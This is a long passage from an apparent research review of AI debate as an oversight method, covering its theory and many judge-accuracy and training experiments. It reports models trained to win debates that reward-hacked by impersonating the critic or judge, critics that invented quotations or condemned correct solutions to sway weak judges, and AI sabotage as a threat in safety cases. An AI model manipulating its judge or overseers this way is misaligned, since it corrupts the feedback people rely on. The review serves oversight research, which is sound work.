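In practice, critics often know something about where errors are likely. Bob might know that Alice tends to misread scanned invoices, and check those first. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of knowledge, which is much of what makes a human reviewer useful.

If Bob has no such knowledge, his criticism of a purely conjunctive argument saves nothing over searching the whole tree. In such an argument, ρ equals q, so ρ^d equals q^d, the number of leaves in the tree. For the eight invoices, this is 2³ = 8, which matches the one debate in eight that Bob won by guessing. No other way of choosing branches would improve his odds.

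### What the opponent still contributes

Bob needs no insight in Li and colleagues' protocol. He solves a linear program and picks a subclaim at random, which a simple program could do for the judge. Li and colleagues emphasise that he doesn't have to know whether any of Alice's answers is right. The guarantee holds however hard the flaws are to find, so it doesn't depend on refuting being easier than lying. This is because the rules exclude arguments that would need a skilled critic.

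Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent. They object that debate relies on two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, Alice alone convinces the judge that she has carried out a long computation correctly, including steps that depend on human judgement. This works if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers would not change the conclusion. Alice must commit to her record of these answers before she learns which ones the judge will check. In the most efficient version, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, so roughly 100 if ε is 1%, but that version is secure only against an Alice with limited computing power.

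Their condition is a special case of low sensitivity in which the judge samples all answers equally. In the example with 66 supporting papers, sampling equally from all 99 would find an error at least 17 times in 99, or about one time in 5.8. Bob samples only the 66 papers that Alice says support her, so he finds an error at least one time in 3.9. But Chen and colleagues need the whole computation to be laid out in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice choose the splits as she goes, so neither approach includes the other.

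Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover works for every computation that depends on a black box. With only one prover, the judge has to check every answer from the black box if the conclusion needs them all to be right. An opponent is therefore most valuable for unstable arguments, which the newer protocols exclude, and only if he can find the flaw more reliably than by picking at random. Barnes wanted a protocol that could detect this situation.

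### Claims that need every part to hold

Many claims that people would want an AI to defend are conjunctive. For example, a program is secure only if none of its functions has an exploitable hole. If Alice supports the claim that a program is secure with one subclaim for each of its 5,000 functions, ρ is 5,000.

Asking more people doesn't fix this. Chen and colleagues suggest putting the same question to several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against occasional mistakes by the judge. But suppose five people read each of 99 invoices. The total still depends on every invoice. An error now requires three wrong readings of one invoice, so Bob can give each of the 495 readings a weight of 1/3, which makes ρ 165. The argument is more robust for its size, but finding a hidden error takes more checks than with 99 single readings.

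Some questions are unstable even though they don't look like a long chain of steps. A commenter on prover-estimator debate gave the example of whether the largest human is male. If men and women were almost the same size on average, the largest of billions of people would still almost always belong to the sex that tends to be larger, so a tiny change in the estimate of which sex that is could reverse the answer.

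Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the questions people care about either have stable arguments or can be checked formally. Scientific conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence may have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs aren't stable, but debaters could write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for the rest. Proving a program secure this way would require a precise definition of "secure", and it is hard to state precisely that no part of a program does anything its users would object to.

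## Does debate help a weaker judge find the right answer?

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge decides small claims correctly. To find out how closely people and language models meet these assumptions, researchers use questions whose answers they already know. They choose a judge who lacks the information or skill to answer reliably, offer the judge a right and a wrong answer, and count how often the judge picks the right one under three conditions.

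- Judge alone: she answers without help.
- Consultancy: a single AI, or a person playing its part, argues for an answer that the researchers assigned, which is wrong half of the time. She can usually ask it questions.
- Debate: two debaters argue for one answer each.

Most of these debates are free-form conversations without a claim tree. The debaters follow instructions and have not been trained by reinforcement learning to win.

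### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Consultancy simulates a bad case of training on approval, in which an AI argues for wrong answers as readily as right ones. Suppose a judge working alone is right 60% of the time, and believes a consultant 90% of the time whatever it argues. She is right in 90% of sessions with an honest consultant and 10% of sessions with a dishonest one, which averages 50% if the two are equally common. If the two sides of a debate cancel out and leave her at 60%, her accuracy is ten percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, even though she does no better than she did alone.

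Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery make the same criticism in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025). A judge should obviously do better after hearing both sides than after hearing only one side, which is wrong half of the time. If she does better with debate than on her own, that means more, because it shows that the debate helped her.

A judge can easily do better with debate than alone if only the debaters have read the text the question is about. Alone, she has to guess, so almost any true information about the text will help her. In the hardest test, she sees everything the debaters see, so debate can help only by improving her reasoning.

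### The first tests, from 2018 to 2022

In the 2018 digit game, the judge was a classifier that named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. When two programs debated, with the dishonest one committed to a digit from the start, these figures rose to 88.9% and 85.2%. The programs chose moves by search, not training. They explored 10,000 continuations before each move and could look up how the judge would respond to any set of pixels. The gains are large, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of choosing informative pixels.

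The first tests with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. These arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, but judges still did about equally well with and without the debate.

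The design may explain both results. The judges had 90 seconds with the text and may have learned more by skimming it than from short arguments they had no reason to trust. Each debater also faced at most one refutation, so a lie in the final statement went unanswered.

### Debaters who had read the story

The experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, led by Julian Michael at New York University, changed all of this. Judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted from the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Nineteen people, including twelve members of the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. They debated questions about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Most people get these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story. Before a debate began, judges almost always gave each answer close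 to a 50% chance.

| | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is modest evidence that debate works better. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers added consultancy four months after starting to collect debates. The gap between debate's 84% accuracy and guessing is far more convincing. The researchers estimate that perfect judging would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

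The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent helps. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time, and in about half of the mistaken consultancies the judge never extracted the evidence that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The most common problem in the mistaken debates, occurring in 46% of them, was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. More skilled debaters should overlook less, though the researchers point out that dishonest debaters would improve too.

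Debate made no detectable difference with GPT-4, whose arguments for wrong answers judges could usually reject without an opponent's help. When GPT-4 argued alone as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same collection of stories. They prompted the models carefully and, in some debates, generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive. Michael summarised the findings in a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. They became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

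This is the trend that debate needs, since it suggests that stronger AIs would improve the judge's verdicts. But Michael noted that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, like the judge in the example above, so consultancy was bound to do badly in the comparison. His group later trained a judge without this weakness and still found that debate worked better as the debaters improved.

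### Why quotations make lies easy to refute

Suppose the question is whether a captain ever left her ship, and Alice argues that she didn't. If one sentence of the story describes the captain stepping onto the Moon, Bob can quote it. The software confirms that the quote is in the story, which settles the dispute. Alice's lie has to be consistent with all 27,700 characters of the story, but Bob can refute it with a quote of at most 250 characters, the limit for one turn.

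The experiment therefore guarantees much of what the case for debate has to assume. Bob can find the flaw because he has read everything the answer depends on, and he can show it to the judge because she knows the quotation is genuine. Alice can attack a true answer by quoting a misleading passage, but she can't invent a passage.

Michael and his colleagues made this harder by excluding questions that needed only a sentence or two of context. The judges still had to interpret and weigh the evidence, after seeing on average only 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in human consultancies. The researchers think judges could believe some claims without a quotation because the opponent would have objected to false ones.

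A flaw in a research plan, by contrast, is usually not stated in the text. Two experts who have read every page may still disagree about whether a measurement is misleading. Experiments with hidden stories are therefore a good test of whether an opponent will bring up evidence that a lone adviser would leave out, but a much weaker test of whether debate can find mistakes in reasoning.

### When the judge can see everything

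Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. The other six hid nothing; five of these covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models served as judges in separate tests. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone.

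| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The only improvement in the last column is weak evidence, because one result with p = 0.037 is not very surprising among several comparisons. On image tasks, debate didn't differ significantly from the judge alone either. Debate beat consultancy in all three kinds of task, but Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. When a task included an article, every judge, even the weakest, did better reading the article than judging a debate about it.

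They explain the table by saying that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as skilled as the debaters. They also suspect that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge arguments. This is plausible, so a judge trained for the task might do better.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. This suggests the debaters weren't using the extra rounds to narrow the dispute.

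Kenton and colleagues also tested the AI arguing for the answer it believes. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the AI whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, they caught its wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. On questions with nothing hidden, the two effects roughly balanced for the strongest judge. A developer might still prefer debate, because approving a wrong answer trains the AI to repeat it.

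### Measuring the reward for honesty

A judge's accuracy can be misleading when the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore score over 90% without providing any oversight.

They propose measuring how much an AI gains by being honest. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the AI's answer when it argues for the truth, and p_F the probability she gives its answer when it argues for a falsehood. The score is

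log p_T − log p_F

If the judge gives the honest AI 80% and the dishonest one 60%, the score is about 0.29. If she gives 90% to whatever she hears, the score is 0, and the AI has no incentive to argue for the truth. The score also makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, because it doesn't depend on how often the consultant lies.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested how much debate and consultancy reward honesty, using 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the AIs making arguments had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate rewarded honesty most. Consultancy rewarded it less than having the judge read one argument without asking questions, and less than having the judge ignore the AI altogether. Talking to the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. But the sample was small, and like the other experiments, this one relied on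 models prompted to lie.

### Judges who start with an opinion

The judges of the science fiction stories had no views about the answers beforehand. People who supervise an AI usually do, and they may already believe that the AI is generally right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 192 people to answer four hard questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw arguments the model wrote for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped a little, but people who read them did no better than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

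This also casts doubt on the gains that Bowman and colleagues reported for people chatting with an unreliable assistant. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam questions and found that people did best on those they hadn't asked the assistant about. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. That strategy scores higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if nobody catches a mistake, but it stops helping once the assistant can answer every question the person can. It can't explain the gains on the long stories, which nobody had time to read.

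Two studies tested debate on people who began with a false belief. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) used contested factual claims, separated judges who held the mainstream view from sceptics, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) built on this design with a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human participants. Its questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the judges started with a false belief that could lead them to others. For example, somebody who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe false claims about American policy towards them.

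Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started unusually low, and people who changed their answers at random would also have moved towards 50%. The rise above 50% is therefore better evidence that debate helped, but it is small. Combining several people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

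Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. These are the results for models that had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

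Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and plenty that could confuse them. Gemma, a small model, ended up guessing. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest, as Kenton and colleagues did, that debate helps when the gap between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges fit this pattern less well, because they benefited from debate even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest.

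### Debate needs a critic who knows more than the judge

The strongest results so far for a judge who can see everything come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In its version of debate, a proposer solves a problem and defends the solution, a critic then says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. Neither debater has to defend an answer it considers false. The baseline is the same proposer defending the same kind of solution without a critic, which is harder to beat than a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

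They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
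| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Critics gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Honest criticism became more convincing here while dishonest or mistaken criticism did not, as debate requires.

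In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as bad as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also stopped checking once there was a critic. It treated the critic's objections as one more opinion and summarised them instead of testing them.

Elasky and colleagues also asked whether debate helps most when a model is much better at checking solutions than at producing them. The critic's advantage over the judge at checking predicted which pairings would succeed, but the gap between a model's checking and producing abilities did not. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense, because a critic that is good at checking is of no use to a judge that is just as good at it. The popular argument that checking is easier than creating leaves out this comparison between critic and judge.

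Rebuttals made no measurable difference either, which fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that three rounds were no better than one. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit and used fewer resources. The experiment is therefore good evidence that criticism by a capable model helps, but it provides no evidence that the longer exchange that distinguishes debate adds anything.

The gap can also become too wide for any of these methods. As Elasky and colleagues report, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, a social deduction game called Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. For a given difference in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the stronger model improved. The games involved different tasks, so the ranking doesn't show which method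 would work best on the same question.

### Could these experiments have detected obfuscated arguments?

In the science fiction debates, the researchers saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments, unlike Barnes and Christiano in their physics debates. They attribute this partly to differences in design. Their debaters could quote evidence and answer the judge's questions, and nobody was deliberately looking for strategies that would break debate.

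Geoffrey Irving thinks that the experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem. Their designs support him.

| Experiment | Why an obfuscated argument was unlikely to appear or be noticed |
|---|---|
| Digit images, 2018 | The whole case consists of six pixels, all of them visible to the judge |
| Parrish and colleagues | The debate ends after one or two rounds, before anyone could follow a long argument |
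| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Both debaters have read the whole story, and a quotation can expose a lie |
| Khan and colleagues | The main tests use the same kind of hidden story |
| Kenton and colleagues | Some questions need several steps, but the debates last three rounds and accuracy doesn't show why a judge was wrong |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | School mathematics problems have short solutions that a capable opponent can check in full |
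| Carro and colleagues | The questions depend on specialised facts and need little reasoning |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs can hide bugs that nobody can find, but no proposer was trying to produce such bugs |

The programming problems come closest to a real test of obfuscation. A critic might be confident that a program is wrong but unable to name an input on which it fails, which would be a small case of obfuscation. Researchers could count such cases, but an overall score mixes them with ordinary mistakes.

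Small samples add to the difficulty. Judges reached the wrong verdict in about 24 of the 154 human debates about stories. If 2% of the 154 debates had gone wrong because of an obfuscated argument, that would be about three debates, and nobody could have told them apart from the other errors using the accuracy figures.

Beth Barnes prefers experiments that test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate get the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. This takes a lot of debates, so researchers can spend little on each one, and the debates are shallow. Irving agrees that a high standard set the physics experiments apart from some of the later ones.

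Testing a method against a high standard can also take fewer debates. Researchers needed 250 human sessions to show, barely, that 84% is better than 74%. A method that is right only 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of producing 29 correct verdicts in a row, so 29 careful debates without a mistake would be good evidence that a method does better than 90%. Showing that it does better than 99% would take 299. The two most accurate judges of the science fiction debates were right in all 36 of their debates, which would meet the lower standard if the researchers had picked those two people in advance.

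Barnes's proposal seems right, but perfect verdicts would mean little unless the dishonest debaters tried as hard to defeat the rules as those in the physics debates did. Current models are less suited to this role because their developers trained them to be honest and helpful. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with models trained only to be helpful. Irving also hopes for more sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, so that researchers don't have to wait for such arguments to turn up.

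### Debate has not faced decomposition at equal cost

No published experiment appears to compare debate and task decomposition on the same questions with the same budget. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling together, but the experiments it cites on judge accuracy are about debate.

The 84% in the science fiction debates and the 69% in Ought's experiment on film reviews don't show which method is better. In both experiments, the text was hidden from the judges and experts could quote from it, but Ought's judges saw only isolated steps and couldn't ask questions. The texts, the questions and the people were also different.

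Results can change when researchers control for the amount of computation used. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a problem to improve their own answers. This kind of debate did no better than a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. Elasky and colleagues' experiment with a single critique raises a similar concern, because a study that ran every round of rebuttal would have overstated how much computation debate needs.

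A fair comparison would have to count the judge's time separately from the models' computation, because debate uses more computation to save the judge's time. The software that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues published could be a starting point, since other researchers can add their own methods to it. So far, Sudhir and colleagues have tested only debate, consultancy and two simpler baselines. Choosing the task is harder. DeepMind's researchers point out that a simple task doesn't need either method, because ordinary human feedback already works well on it, while a task too complex for current models gives them nothing to learn from.

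## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Almost all of the debaters in these experiments were prompted to debate rather than trained to win. The argument for debate, however, is about what models learn when developers reward them for winning, and a prompted model shows only how they behave before that training. A prompted model may never impersonate the judge to win, but a model trained on thousands of debates will probably find such tricks if they help it win. The opponent is supposed to prevent them from working.

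Training also changes what counts as success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about experiments at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's role is to make her rewards accurate. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they don't mind if Bob lies as long as Alice's answers end up correct.

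### One round of training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both Alice and Bob on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A round has five steps:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution with a final answer.
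2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. He loses reward if it exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
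5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely.

To compare responses, the system generates several versions of one turn, leaving the earlier turns unchanged. Suppose Bob writes four critiques of the same solution, the judge gives eight verdicts on each, and Alice wins six, four, seven and three of them. Bob's reward for each critique is the share of verdicts he wins, so he gets 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.625, and training makes critiques like the fourth more common. About half the time, the system varies Alice's solution instead. The judge never changes, and the rewards don't depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

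### An early gain in the judge's accuracy

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, originally agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, so they trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments to correct this. The debaters learned from pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

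Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The debate result was the first success of its kind, after a 2023 attempt by Ansh Radhakrishnan found no significant improvement. But the researchers assigned the answers that the models argued for, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would learn to choose correct ones.

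The paper also provides little evidence that refutation matters. When the judge read speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant disappeared. However, the judge's accuracy with two consultants didn't improve as the consultants became more persuasive.

### Training with and without an opponent

In the DeepMind experiment, Alice chose her own answer and the judge saw the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of rewarding her. In the first, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read her solution without a critique. The second rewarded her for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

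| How Alice earns her reward | Highest accuracy on problems kept out of training |
|---|---|
| The judge accepts her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge accepts her solution after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Her answer matches the correct one | 77.3% |

The judge model solved 66.7% of these problems on its own. Debate raised Alice's peak accuracy by about two points, which is 45% of the possible gain over RLAIF. The evidence is modest because there were only three runs without Bob, four with him and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

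The difference after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern called reward hacking. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

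When Alice trained without her opponent, Bob, she learned to add comments that impersonated him or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was present, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

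Kenton and colleagues also found that Alice learned to fool the judge faster when they trained her on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a trick for fooling the judge may work on almost any problem, while mathematical skills apply to fewer of them. Alice can discover a trick once and reuse it thousands of times, which is an advantage for dishonesty that we miss if we only compare the effort of telling one lie with the effort of refuting it.

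### The critic learns to exploit the judge too

In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer. The judge favoured long critiques, so Bob won on almost every problem, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The word limits prevented this, but an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

Even with the limits, Bob used bold text, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws. He also pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and quibbled about ambiguities in the problems. In some runs, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely later, because he got no reward for conceding. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

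Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. One judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words).

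The critic learned to condemn every solution, including correct ones, in harsh language. In the version where it spoke twice, it first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge began to reject many correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, made the same mistake more gradually. The rules encouraged this strategy because the critic gained only from rejections and always had the last word.

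### Better answers from a worse judge

The proposer's accuracy nevertheless rose throughout that experiment. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on correct answers. The result comes from a single set of runs, but it shows why researchers need to measure the proposer's accuracy and the judge's separately.

Suppose half of Alice's solutions are correct, and Bob learns to denounce all of them:

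| | Judge accepts a correct solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| After training | 20% | 5% | 57.5% |

The judge has become much less accurate, and Alice usually loses even when she is right. But a correct solution still earns her 0.15 more on average than a wrong one, down from 0.5 before training. Training continues to favour correct answers, only more weakly, until the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate. A developer might tolerate this if they only want a better problem solver, but not if they want to rely on the judge's verdicts when people use the system.

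In the 2024 experiment, the judge became more accurate while the answers stayed fixed. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer became more accurate and the judge's verdicts mostly remained useful. Wells and colleagues found that the proposals improved but the verdicts got worse. Two reports on the same training run could reach opposite conclusions if one measured only the proposals and the other only the verdicts.

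### Telling right from wrong is easier than convincing the judge

To find out what limited Bob, Kenton and colleagues trained him against a fixed Alice, with rewards based on the correct answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for correctly saying whether her answer was right, but he improved slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for him to learn from.

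This is evidence against the assumption that a critic who can recognise a wrong answer can also get the judge to reject it. Persuading the judge may have been harder in this task than it would be in others, because the verdict depended only on the final answer. Even if Bob exposes a faulty step, Alice's answer may still be correct, so the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Pointing to a faulty step would be more useful if Alice had to defend her reasoning as well as her answer.

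Letting a debater reply can also help the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could write a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for longer, and Alice was nearly as accurate as she was under the stronger judge without a rebuttal. Rebuttals brought no advantage with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore not hold for judges who can't check a critique themselves.

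### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by selecting from many responses. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acted as judge and scored every pair. The researchers could then favour the solutions with the highest scores, as training would, and separately favour the critiques that lowered the judge's scores the most.

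On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic, but raised it when the judge saw ordinary critiques. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no further measurable difference, either on these problems or on visual puzzles and formal proofs. If this holds in training, developers may need a critic but may not need to train it to win.

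Kenton and colleagues found signs of the opposite in preliminary experiments, where critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The two results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used only 28 questions, and selecting from 50 solutions can't reveal a trick that the original model would almost never try, whereas long training gives Alice time to find the weaknesses of a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method is too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critics.

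### Better rewards are not yet better models

Elasky and colleagues measured the rewards that training would use but didn't train any models. Their critics mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce these gains, so they weren't simply due to extra computation.

A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems. Its judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. With the larger Qwen models, a measure of how many cases the judge identified correctly was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this gap may be because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But the researchers think judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, which a critic could learn to exploit in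 training.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. On mathematics with the gpt-oss models, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 when the proposer defended its solution without a critic. But it was 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution, so the critic mostly made up for the harm done by the proposer's extra arguments. With the larger Qwen models, debate did better than showing the judge only the solution, by 0.690 to 0.641 on mathematics and 0.833 to 0.661 on programming.

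Julian Michael objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree. The researchers accepted that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both kinds of debate. Using a critic with no reason to oppose correct solutions avoids the problem Wells and colleagues saw, but it doesn't test whether debate would work when that problem is present.

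### The one attempt to train a recursive protocol

In these experiments, the debaters never narrow a dispute to one branch of a claim tree. The judge reads Alice's whole solution, so the experiments don't test whether reading only the disputed branch would be enough. Arcadia Alignment mentions recursive protocols as future work.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) appears to describe the only attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate, where Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim and Alice chooses which one to pursue. Guan and Hou used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters and questions about long stories. Larger models checked the subclaims, and training rewarded Bob for probabilities that matched these checks. This is more supervision than in the theoretical protocol, where the judge checks only one leaf.

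Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and Alice hardly changed from the original model. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities close to 50% even though he could read the story.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't translate into strategies that models can learn, and say model size isn't the only reason. Their data don't support such a broad conclusion. If Alice hasn't learned to pursue rewards, her behaviour can't show which strategies the rewards favour. The claim trees were also shallow, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their experiment mostly shows that small models struggle to split claims sensibly. Guan and Hou propose starting with reliable checks and coherent subclaims, then training Bob alone, and only later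 training both players and testing them on hidden flaws.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

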